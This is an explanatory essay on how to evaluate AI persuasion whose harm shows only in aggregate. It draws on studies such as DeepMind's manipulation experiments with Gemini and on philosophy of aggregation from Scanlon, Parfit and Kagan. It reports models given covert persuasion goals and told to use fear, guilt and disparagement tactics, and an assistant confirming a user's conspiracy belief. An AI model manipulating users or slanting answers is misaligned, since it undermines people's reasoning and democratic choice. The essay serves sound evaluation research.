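# Evaluating AI Persuasion Whose Harm Appears Only in Aggregate

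## Why tiny effects on individuals can matter

Persuasion and manipulation evaluations test whether and how an AI system can change what people believe or do. AI developers, government institutes and university researchers run them. Typically, hundreds or thousands of volunteers talk with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and state their opinions before and after. A system that barely changes opinions in these tests could still be harmful if it has millions of users, as the invented example below shows.

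Suppose 20 million voters use the same AI assistant in the months before a two-party election, and its answers lean slightly toward one party. By polling day, the assistant has raised that party's support among these users by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 50% to 50.2%. That means 40,000 people have switched sides. Each switch takes a vote from one party and adds it to the other, so the gap between the parties moves by 80,000 votes. No user notices anything, and 499 in every 500 vote as they would have anyway.

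A harm is *aggregate* when it is serious for a population but its effect on a typical member is negligible. Whether the 40,000 votes are such a harm depends partly on how the assistant won them and partly on what they changed.

### What it means to speak of an effect

*Persuasion* is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, makes roughly the same distinction. The distinction is hard to apply, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation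 from legitimate influence. For example, an assistant that mentions one party's successes a little more often than the other's, but says nothing false, could be classed as either.

Such an assistant may not be trying to persuade anyone, either. Its lean could come from a developer's instruction, or from training data that nobody checked for balance. The effect on votes is the same whether or not the influence is deliberate, but evaluations mostly look at deliberate influence. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, gave the model a covert goal in both conditions where people talked with it. A *directional bias*, meaning a consistent lean that no one asked for, needs a different test.

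The *average effect* of an influence is the mean difference in some outcome between people exposed to it and comparable people who were not. Comparable people are hard to find. People who choose to use an assistant may be younger than other voters, or already drifting toward one party, and a survey comparing them with non-users would mix those differences with the assistant's effect. Comparing users' opinions with their own earlier ones is no better, because opinions change during a campaign for many reasons. Random assignment solves both problems. If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so any gap between them that is too large for chance is due to the assistant.

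In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) tested whether a Facebook message could raise turnout among American adults who opened the site on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with photographs of friends who had clicked a button reading "I Voted". Some 611,000 saw the message without the photographs, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers looked up 6.3 million users in public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw the photographs than among those who saw no message, while the message without photographs made no difference. National turnout had risen by 0.6 points since the previous midterm election, and without the group that saw no message, nobody could have said how much of that rise, if any, was due to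 Facebook.

An experiment like this measures only an average effect. No one can observe the same voter both with and without the message, so the researchers could not identify anyone who voted because of it, and no one could identify the 40,000 either. The size of an effect also depends on what the comparison group gets. In the DeepMind study, the control group read information cards that themselves favoured one option, so the results measure what conversation adds to the effect of slanted reading. The voters' assistant might have an effect of 0.2 points compared with no assistant, but none compared with a search engine with the same slant.

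Converting an average effect into a number of votes requires two more quantities. *Exposure* is how many people encounter an influence, and how often. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* emphasizes frequency. It argues that existing political persuasion has small effects partly because personal attention is scarce, and that hours spent with AI companions or assistants would remove that limit. *Persistence* is the share of an initial effect that remains after a stated time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that five to ten months after people had talked with an AI persuader, the effect was much smaller than at first but still detectable.

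The number of people still moved on polling day is then the number exposed, times the initial average effect, times the fraction of that effect that lasts. The invented figure of 0.2 points is the effect on polling day. An assistant that moved its users by 0.8 points in the summer would produce the same 40,000 votes if a quarter of the effect lasted until the autumn. If 0.2 points were the summer effect and a quarter of it lasted, only 10,000 votes would be left.

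### Four ways a negligible average can be a serious harm

The simplest case is one in which many people each lose a little money. If an assistant steers 20 million users toward slightly more expensive insurance, costing each of them 50 cents a year, they lose 10 million dollars a year in total. Other losses are harder to add up, as a second Facebook experiment illustrates. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report altering the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in 2012, hiding some of their friends' cheerful posts from one group and some of the gloomy ones from another. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used fewer positive words themselves, by a tenth of a percentage point, and slightly more negative ones. The smallest effect had a standardized size of 0.001, meaning that the groups differed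 by a thousandth of the ordinary spread between people. The researchers calculated that even this would correspond to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's scale in early 2013. That figure is a count of words, so it does not show that anyone was noticeably unhappier. Whether many imperceptible losses of mood add up to one large loss is a question for moral philosophy.

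Elections work differently, because the outcome changes only when votes cross a threshold. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Had 269 of his voters there chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have won. An assistant with an effect of 0.2 percentage points would need only about 135,000 users among Florida's voters to move that many. In a state with a margin of 100,000 votes, the same assistant with the same number of users would not have changed the winner. Evaluators therefore need to know about the election as well as the model to judge whether a small shift is dangerous in this way, and before polling day they can at most estimate the probability that it will change the result.

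A tiny average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. On an opinion scale from 0 to 100, an average shift of 0.2 points may mean that everyone moved by 0.2 points, or that one person in a hundred moved by 20 and the rest didn't move. The average can also hide shifts in opposite directions. If the voters' assistant moved 540,000 users to one party and 500,000 to the other, it would have changed more than a million votes, but the net result would again be 40,000.

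There is some evidence from actual use about conversations that go badly wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found a severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of them. In one such case, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy of stalkers. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this daily. The study had no control group and mostly rated what a conversation could lead to, so it doesn't show how many of these users would have held the same beliefs without a chatbot. Still, an average over all users would have shown almost no effect, because most of them were asking about software or something equally harmless.

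In the remaining pattern, the harm is to something people share, and every individual may benefit. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors, some unaided and some with ideas from an AI system. Independent judges generally rated the metaphors written with AI ideas as more creative, so a tester who scored the writers one at a time would have recorded an improvement. But the measured similarity between metaphors on the same topic rose from 0.421 to 0.457 for native speakers and from 0.398 to 0.451 for non-native speakers. The metaphors remained varied when the AI system only polished the explanation of a metaphor the writer had already thought of, so the loss of variety came from the borrowed ideas.

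The step from metaphors to political opinions is still largely conjecture. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews reasons to expect that people who rely on the same few models will come to reason in similar ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) raises the possibility of a "subtle but cumulative convergence" of users' beliefs, given that many models have measurable political leanings. The usual measure, the average effect, could miss this convergence completely. If opinions moved toward the middle from both sides and the mean stayed the same, the average effect would be exactly zero. An evaluator would have to compare users with one another to detect the change. The legal article *Beyond the individual* argues similarly that harm to society is distinct from harm to individuals and to groups of individuals.

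### Why size alone does not make influence wrongful

The small effects of ordinary advocacy also add up. Newspapers endorse candidates and unions canvass their members, each hoping to move tens of thousands of people slightly. Bond and colleagues estimated that the Facebook message produced about 340,000 extra votes, some 60,000 from people who saw it and 280,000 from their close friends. That is more than eight times the total in the invented example. But the message only encouraged people to vote, whichever candidate they preferred, and on most views of democracy higher turnout is good. The judgement would change if the company had shown the same message only to supporters of one party, even though no individual user would have been treated worse.

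Suppose the 40,000 people persuaded by the voters' assistant had misunderstood a party's tax plan, and the assistant explained the plan correctly to anyone who asked. The shift would be just as large and could just as easily decide the election, but it is hard to see whom it would wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that cheap, skilful persuasion could even help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. A test that treated every large total effect as harmful would condemn public health campaigns along with propaganda.

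A small effect does not excuse the way an experiment was conducted either. After the experiment on emotions was published, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. That concern would apply even if the measured effect had been zero.

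According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to use methods that help people weigh evidence for themselves. On this view, an assistant's reach is a reason to take more care over how it influences people, but not a reason to call all such influence wrong.

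### Five positions and what divides them

Evaluators could take at least five defensible views of the 40,000 votes. The first is that they should judge each conversation by itself, because repeating an honest exchange doesn't make it wrong, and manipulation is wrong even when it fails. The second is that they should multiply the average effect by the number of people exposed and judge the total, however small each user's share. The third is that many actors cause the harm jointly, including rival developers, campaigns and platforms, so testing one system in isolation is the wrong approach. The fourth is that the injured party is a group, such as an electorate or a minority within it, whose interests can suffer even if no member can identify a loss. The fifth is held by political scientists who doubt that mass persuasion achieves much outside the laboratory, and who would want proof that the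 40,000 votes are real before anyone designs a test for them.

Some of this disagreement is moral, and data can't settle it. Someone who judges each conversation on its own doesn't need to know how many votes moved. But the advocate of adding up effects and the sceptic could in principle settle much of their disagreement by measurement. Bengio and colleagues list experiments in which AI-written arguments and conversations shifted opinions on policy by around 10 percentage points, fifty times the figure in the example. They also find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective in the real world, where a persuader must first get people's attention and then compete with other voices. So it matters how much of a laboratory effect remains in ordinary use, how long it lasts, and how many people it affects.

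The total effect also depends on whether different assistants lean the same way, since opposite leans would partly cancel, and on whether users pass their changed opinions on. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a social network in which 60% of users communicate through a biased AI system. The average opinion of the whole network drifts in the direction of the bias, most strongly when opinion was almost evenly split at the start. Evidence is needed to establish whether real networks behave like the model and whether any feasible experiment could detect a shift of 0.2 points. Laws and developers' own tests already count some of these effects as harm and leave others out.

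## Judging each conversation by itself

Suppose the voters' assistant won its 40,000 votes by frightening people with false stories about the other party. Someone who judges each conversation by itself would say the assistant wronged all 20 million people it told these stories to, including those whose votes did not change. On this view, honest answers that won the same votes would have wronged nobody, so evaluators should judge a system by what it does to one person and use the number of users only to work out how often that happens.

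### Manipulation as a wrong to one person

The position depends on separating two kinds of harm, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues do in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). *Process harm* is the wrong of manipulating someone, whether or not it changes their mind. *Outcome harm* is the damage a changed belief or action does to someone. Either can occur without the other. An AI coach that gives good reasons for a healthier diet does no process harm, but there is outcome harm if the user then develops an eating disorder. A chatbot that tries and fails to scare a user into buying pills does only process harm.

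The usual explanation of process harm is that manipulation attacks a person's autonomy, the ability to make decisions for one's own reasons. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Susser and colleagues imagine a well-meaning manipulator who subtly gets a man to eat better, exercise and work hard. The man becomes healthier and perhaps richer, but he no longer understands why he behaves as he does. They conclude that the basic harm is to the process of deciding, not its result. They also think online manipulation threatens democracy, but they base this on individual autonomy too, arguing that we value elections because we believe voters can make up their own minds.

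Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. The manipulation seems justified, but it would have been better to learn the location without it. This suggests that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. On a weaker view, manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and in some settings, such as a feint in football, there is nothing wrong with it. Either view gives evaluators a reason to look for manipulation before they know what it leads to.

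Some philosophers reject even this much. Noggle describes Sarah Buss's argument that manipulation leaves people free to choose and is often harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can fall victim to manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so the claim that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence. These objections weaken the claim that every manipulative message does harm, but they don't support judging by totals, because Buss and Gibert are also asking what one party does to another.

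Intent is a harder problem for evaluators. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, an assistant with an accidental lean can't manipulate anyone, because nobody intended the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several ways around this. One could drop the requirement of intent, say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care over how their system would influence people. If carelessness is enough for blame, testing for manipulation is part of the care that designers owe their users.

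### Why trivial complaints may not outweigh a grave one

A separate argument for looking at one person at a time comes from the ethics of rescue. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so people can't combine their complaints. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

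But never adding complaints together would mean saving one person from death rather than a million from paralysis, which is hard to accept. Scanlon and another philosopher, Frances Kamm, therefore allow numbers to count when the harms are close enough in seriousness, a compromise known as *limited aggregation*. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) develops this into a step-by-step principle. The strength of a person's claim to help depends on how much they stand to gain and how badly off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength. Enough cases of paraplegia can then outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches can.

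The principle needs a test for which claims are relevant. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve proposes asking whether someone with the weaker claim could permissibly put it ahead of the stronger one. A man about to become paraplegic may use his own resources to prevent that, even if a stranger will die without them, but he may not let the stranger die to spare himself a headache. Voorhoeve also cites an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that headaches never could, while 31% thought that neither could and 4% that both could. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample probably contained too many people with an interest in the question, but the view clearly appeals to more than a few specialists.

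Suppose a developer has time to fix only one of two faults in an assistant. One fault costs 20 million users 50 cents a year each. The other will lead one user in distress to suicide. Under limited aggregation, the developer should fix the fatal fault, even if the first affected a billion people.

But this doesn't mean developers may ignore small effects. Whether a claim is relevant depends on what competes with it, so if fixing the 50-cent fault would not seriously burden anyone, the 20 million small claims count in full. Someone who loses medical treatment because an election was swayed also has a grave complaint, even though a voter whose support shifted slightly has little to complain about. The argument is therefore strongest where the final harm, and not just the influence, is spread thinly across many people.

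### Parfit's reply from repeated choices

In *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003), Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to treat any benefit as too small to count. He rejected the claim that we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. A year has 525,600 minutes. In a hypothetical community of 1,051,201 people, each person has a turn as the candidate for the extra year. On each turn, we can give that person the year or give everyone else a minute.

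If we choose the year every time, each person gains one year on their own turn. They miss out on a minute on each of the other 1,051,200 turns, and those minutes add up to two years. Everyone therefore ends up with a year less than if we had always chosen the minutes. Likewise, if we always save one person from a year of pain rather than everyone else from a minute of it, everyone suffers an extra year of pain.

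Software can repeat small harms in a similar way. An assistant that gives slightly biased advice on insurance may do the same for energy tariffs, hotels and hundreds of other purchases. If each of 400 such biases costs a user 50 cents a year, a developer who dismisses them all as trivial has cost that user 200 dollars a year. The analogy is imperfect, because everyone in Parfit's community gets a turn at the large benefit, whereas a developer who always deals with grave harms first protects only the few users who would have suffered them.

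Defenders of limited aggregation reply that a choice can be right each time even though the whole series is bad. Wu (2021) makes this case in *Aggregation and Reductio*, against related arguments by the philosopher Joe Horton. Wu separates three questions: what to do at a particular moment, which series of acts to perform, and which final outcome to choose. Arguments from repetition rely on principles that derive the answer to one question from the answer to another, and Wu thinks these principles fail in other cases too. Suppose you could spare a hundred people an hour of great pain by enduring one more second of it yourself. It seems you must endure it, however many seconds you have already endured. Yet morality doesn't seem to require anyone to endure decades of agony, even to spare a vast number of people an hour each. If being required to make each sacrifice doesn't imply being required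 to make them all, the same may be true of the choices in Parfit's case.

This may be an adequate defense of limited aggregation as a view about single choices, but a developer usually sets one policy for millions of conversations before they take place, which is closer to choosing the whole series. In Parfit's community, a policy of always choosing the year would leave each person with a year less of life, and nobody would call that complaint trivial. We could then use Voorhoeve's principle to condemn the policy and still accept what it implies about headaches.

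### Testing before release

There are practical reasons to judge single conversations, however these questions are settled. Before releasing a model, a developer can test its conversations in a laboratory, but not its effect on an election. Akbulut and colleagues point out that before release, the model's own behaviour is what evaluators can reliably record. Outcomes have many other causes and vary from person to person. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that persuades users to count calories, which may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. They add that people agree more readily that manipulation is bad than that a particular outcome is bad.

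However, a slant can be invisible in a single conversation. If an assistant mentions one party's successes more often than the other's, each answer may still be what a fair-minded person would say, and evaluators would see the pattern only by comparing thousands of answers. They may therefore need to examine many people's conversations to judge how a system treats any one person.

### What the DeepMind study found

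In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published the fullest evaluation of single conversations so far. They ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. The 10,101 participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with arguments on them. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in both versions of the conversation. In one, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other, they told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

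Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could back it with money. In the policy studies, they could donate some or all of a bonus (three dollars in the US) to a campaign group that shared their final view. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed they were giving up real money.

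The table shows percentages calculated from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows on switching include only people who initially disagreed with the side that the cards or the model favoured.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a covert goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
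| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects on financial decisions. In the policy studies it changed opinions, but the small increase in donations could be due to chance. On health, the model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards at getting people to switch. Participants found it repetitive and unhelpful on this subject, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

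Results also differed between countries, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them became more confident in their original view. A developer that tests conversations on one subject in one country therefore can't assume the results will hold elsewhere, even for individual users.

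### Why more manipulation did not mean more persuasion

The researchers also measured process harm, but only in the policy studies. They used an AI judge to search the model's responses for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and turning people against another group. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the model had only the covert goal. Both figures are rough, because the judge matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples, though it was right about 95% of the time on clear ones. In separate conversations with simulated users, where the model's only task was to help someone decide, the judge found tactics in 1.9% of responses.

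The model told to manipulate thus used these tactics more than three times as often as the model with only a covert goal, but the two did not differ significantly in their effects on policy opinions, petition signing and donations. One reason may be that some tactics backfired, which a simple count of tactics does not show. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant.

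Both versions of the model may have persuaded people mainly with facts and arguments. About 70% of responses contained none of the eight tactics, even when the model had instructions to use them, and the researchers counted any change of mind as a success, including one that followed from good reasons. The links between particular tactics and success are also only correlations. The model may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

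El-Sayed and colleagues expected manipulation to lead to bad outcomes, so preventing it would also prevent many of those outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues considered that if the two were correlated closely enough, counting manipulative tactics before release might help predict a model's effects afterward. Their data don't support using process harm this way. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself should still worry about the 8.8%, but that figure doesn't predict how many minds the model will change.

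### From small harms to large ones

The stakes in these studies were low partly because causing participants real harm would be unethical. The harms studied therefore fall below the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative systems only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. But the researchers also studied minor harms because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, so they treat small effects in the laboratory as a possible warning of large ones outside it.

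They also acknowledge that studying one person talking with one model only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or whole societies. In Google DeepMind's own summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world, though the company uses these evaluations to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

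With about 1,200 people in each group, the researchers could not distinguish a difference of 2.5 percentage points in the donation figures from chance. The voters' assistant moved its users by 0.2 points, less than a tenth as much, so a study of this size would probably miss its effect.

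## Adding small effects together

An evaluator who adds up small effects needs studies that can detect a shift of 0.2 percentage points, because they judge the total as they would an equally large harm from a single cause. Someone who judges each conversation by itself can accept a study that misses such a shift, because they are looking for manipulation rather than measuring changes in votes.

### Parfit's five mistakes

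The classic defence of this way of counting is the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One mistake is to measure an act by its share of what a group achieves. Suppose a lift will bring up a hundred trapped miners if four people stand on a platform. If a fifth person joins them and we divide the credit equally, each has saved twenty lives. But the fifth person changed nothing, and could have saved ten other people elsewhere. Another mistake is to consider only the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot made a difference, yet both people acted wrongly because together they killed him.

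The other three mistakes are to ignore very small chances, very small effects and imperceptible effects, even when they affect an enormous number of people. Parfit uses voting to illustrate small chances. Suppose a voter in a large, closely contested state has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and 200 million Americans will live with the result. The *expected benefit* of a vote is the benefit it might bring multiplied by the chance of bringing it. If the better candidate would leave the average American 100 dollars better off, the total benefit would be 20 billion dollars, and one vote would be worth an expected 200 dollars to the country. That is a good reason for someone who cares about other people to spend an hour at a polling station.

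Small risks also matter when people take them often. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore every risk of one in a million. Their many reactors might then contain many components that each have that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and before long one would.

Parfit's best-known example, the Harmless Torturers, is about imperceptible effects. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button once, which turns the switch by one step on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks it would be absurd to conclude that the torturers have stopped acting wrongly.

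Parfit gives two explanations of why the torturers still act wrongly. The simpler one is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. In a late talk, he compared this to the hour hand of a clock, which moves too slowly for us to see. If so, each torturer adds a little pain to each of a thousand victims. Chappell calculates in *Parfit's Ethics* (2021) that a thousandth of a torture for each of a thousand people adds up to one whole torture. The other explanation is that each torturer belongs to a group that inflicts great suffering, even if no single press of a button hurts anybody.

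Parfit believed the first explanation but preferred to rely on the second, because many people reject the first. They think that if the victims were already in pain from natural causes, a torturer acting alone could press his button once without doing anything wrong.

A developer has less of an excuse than these torturers. One decision about how the voters' assistant describes the parties governs all its conversations, so the developer alone causes the whole shift of 40,000 votes, while each torturer was one of 1,000. The shift also comes from small chances rather than imperceptible harms, since each user has on average a 1 in 500 chance of switching parties, and each switch moves a whole vote. Parfit thought ignoring small chances was harder to defend than ignoring imperceptible benefits, because an imperceptible benefit may not be a benefit at all, whereas even a tiny chance of a benefit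 is a real chance. Adding up slight losses of mood, as in the Facebook experiment on emotions, therefore depends on the more disputed claim that imperceptible harms count.

### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds it hard to believe that pain can get worse without feeling worse, and tries to explain every case by a small chance of causing a large harm instead. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Whenever 25 chickens have sold, the butcher orders another crate, and a farm raises and kills 25 more birds. Most purchases therefore change nothing. But a customer who has no idea how many chickens have sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected harm of buying a chicken is the death of one chicken.

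The reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the crate. Suppose every *k*th act triggers a harm of size *kh*. Each act then has a 1/*k* chance of triggering it, and its expected harm is

(1/*k*) × *kh* = *h*.

The *k* cancels out. If crates held 1,000, a customer would be much less likely to make a difference, but the difference would be proportionally larger. Since *h* is also the average harm per act, someone who doesn't know where the thresholds lie can treat each act as if it did that much harm.

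Kagan adds that the customer who buys the 25th chicken isn't special, because the order would not have gone out at that moment if anyone earlier in the queue had stayed away. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If 75 people buy chickens, one crate fewer would have been ordered if any one of them had stayed away, but with 67 buyers no single purchase changes the number of crates. A customer who thinks every remainder is equally likely when the day's total is divided by 25 still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference. But Kagan accepts that a customer who learns from a reliable source that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day knows that a 67th purchase is harmless.

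Critics argue that we often do have such knowledge. *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (Hedden, 2020) discusses the philosopher Mark Budolfson's example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 and disposes of the rest. He would print more only if sales passed 18,000. One more sale has almost no chance of pushing sales past that threshold, so its expected effect on production is far below the average effect per sale.

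Hedden replies that shoppers don't have such precise knowledge of the world's chicken farms. Slack in the supply chain moves the thresholds further apart without removing them, and people who can't tell how close they are to a threshold should still expect to do roughly average harm. Hedden makes an exception for voting, because people can use polls to estimate how close they are to a threshold.

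### The chance of changing the winner

Suppose that without the voters' assistant, the result could be anything from a 500,000-vote win for one party to a 500,000-vote win for the other, with every margin equally likely. The 40,000 people who switch move the margin by 80,000 votes. That changes the winner only if the party the assistant favours would otherwise have lost by fewer than 80,000. Those losses make up 80,000 of the million possible margins, so the probability that the assistant changes the winner is 8%.

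Applying Kagan's reasoning to each vote separately gives the same answer. A single switched vote moves the margin by two, so it has a 2 in a million chance of being decisive, and across 40,000 votes those chances add up to 8%. If the worse government would cost the country 10 billion dollars, the assistant's expected harm is 800 million dollars, or 40 dollars per user.

The chance of changing the winner is much smaller when the race isn't close. If the favoured party were certain to lose by at least 500,000 votes, the chance would be zero. Forecasts are rarely that definite, so the table below uses a bell curve centred on the other party's forecast lead. It assumes a standard deviation of 250,000 votes, which means that about two-thirds of results fall within 250,000 votes of the forecast.

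| Other party's forecast lead | Chance that the assistant changes the winner |
|---|---|
| None (tied race) | 13% |
| 250,000 votes | 9% |
| 500,000 votes | 2.4% |
| 750,000 votes | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 votes | 0.008% |

In the last row, the same assistant wins the same 40,000 votes but is about 1,500 times less likely to change the result than in a tied race. An evaluator who assigned a fixed value to each switched vote would be badly wrong in most safe seats and one-sided elections.

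Developers, however, release a model before they know which elections it might affect, and people may use the same model in many of them. If the assistant had an independent 8% chance of changing the winner in each of 20 close elections, it would have an 81% chance of changing at least one. Like Parfit's engineers, a developer who considered each chance separately and dismissed it as too small to matter would probably cause the kind of outcome they had dismissed.

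But a different winner isn't necessarily a worse one. Hedden notes that voters should discount the expected benefit of voting if they aren't sure which candidate is better. An evaluator with no opinion about which party would govern better must think the assistant equally likely to do good and harm, so its expected effect on the quality of government is zero. To count the 8% as a harm anyway, they would have to object to how the winner changed, for example because the assistant's slant overrode the choice voters would otherwise have made. So even someone who adds up effects may need the idea of process harm to explain why the total is bad.

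### When no single act triggers the harm

An election has a precise threshold, but many aggregate harms don't seem to. It is hard to believe that any single slanted answer turns a tolerant public into an intolerant one. If none does, each answer has zero chance of making things worse, and Kagan's calculation gives it an expected harm of zero.

Kagan argues that such cases are impossible. If we asked a torture victim "Are you in pain?" after each turn of the switch, the answer would be no at the start and yes after a thousand turns. Somewhere in between, the answer must change, if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one, and the victim's experience must have changed at that point too. Kagan concludes that every collective harm has at least one trigger, even if nobody can find it.

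Julia Nefsky's *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) rejects this proof. Hedden reports her objection that what people say about their pain may not match how it feels, so their words could change at some step even if the pain doesn't. She also objects that a state can feel different from the one before it without feeling worse. Finally, she accuses Kagan of brushing aside the *sorites paradox*, an old puzzle about vague words in which adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet adding enough of them does.

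Nefsky's argument applies to fairness as well as pain. Suppose two poor communities have an equal claim to a supply of clean water, so fairness requires an approximately equal division. Moving a few drops from one side to the other doesn't make the division any less fair, but moving enough drops would. A slanted assistant could be similar, since one extra favourable mention of a party hardly makes the assistant's political coverage unfair.

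Philosophers still disagree about how strong these objections are. *What Is the Point of Helping?* treats them as decisive against Kagan's approach, while Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks they expose serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but don't show that his conclusion is false.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, answers the torturers' argument without relying on reports of pain or a theory of vagueness. Suppose a machine causes no discomfort at level 0 and horrible discomfort at level 1,000, and that no level is worse than the one before it. Compare two lotteries. The first picks a level from 0 to 999 at random, and the second uses the same draw but adds one level. By assumption, the extra level makes the victim no worse off whichever number is drawn, so it seems permissible to choose the second lottery.

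But both lotteries offer the same chance of every level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that the second replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort with a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible discomfort, and nobody would think that a fair exchange. So one of the assumptions must be false. Either some level is worse than the one before it, or an act can be wrong even though it is guaranteed not to leave the victim worse off. The torturers' excuse fails in either case because it depends on both assumptions.

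Hedden partly agrees with Kagan and partly with Nefsky. He argues that "exactly as painful as" works like "exactly as tall as". If A is exactly as painful as B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. A thousand steps that each leave the pain exactly the same can't lead from comfort to agony, so at least one step must change the pain, whether or not the victim can tell.

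Some outcomes, however, are hard to rank even though they aren't exactly equal. A job in philosophy may be neither better nor worse than a job in journalism. If the jobs were exactly equal, paying the philosopher 100 dollars more would make the philosophy job better, but the raise may still leave them hard to rank. Philosophers call such options *on a par*. A series of steps could then lead from a good outcome to a bad one without any step making things worse. Hedden thinks climate change may be an example, because a little more warming helps some people and animals and hurts others.

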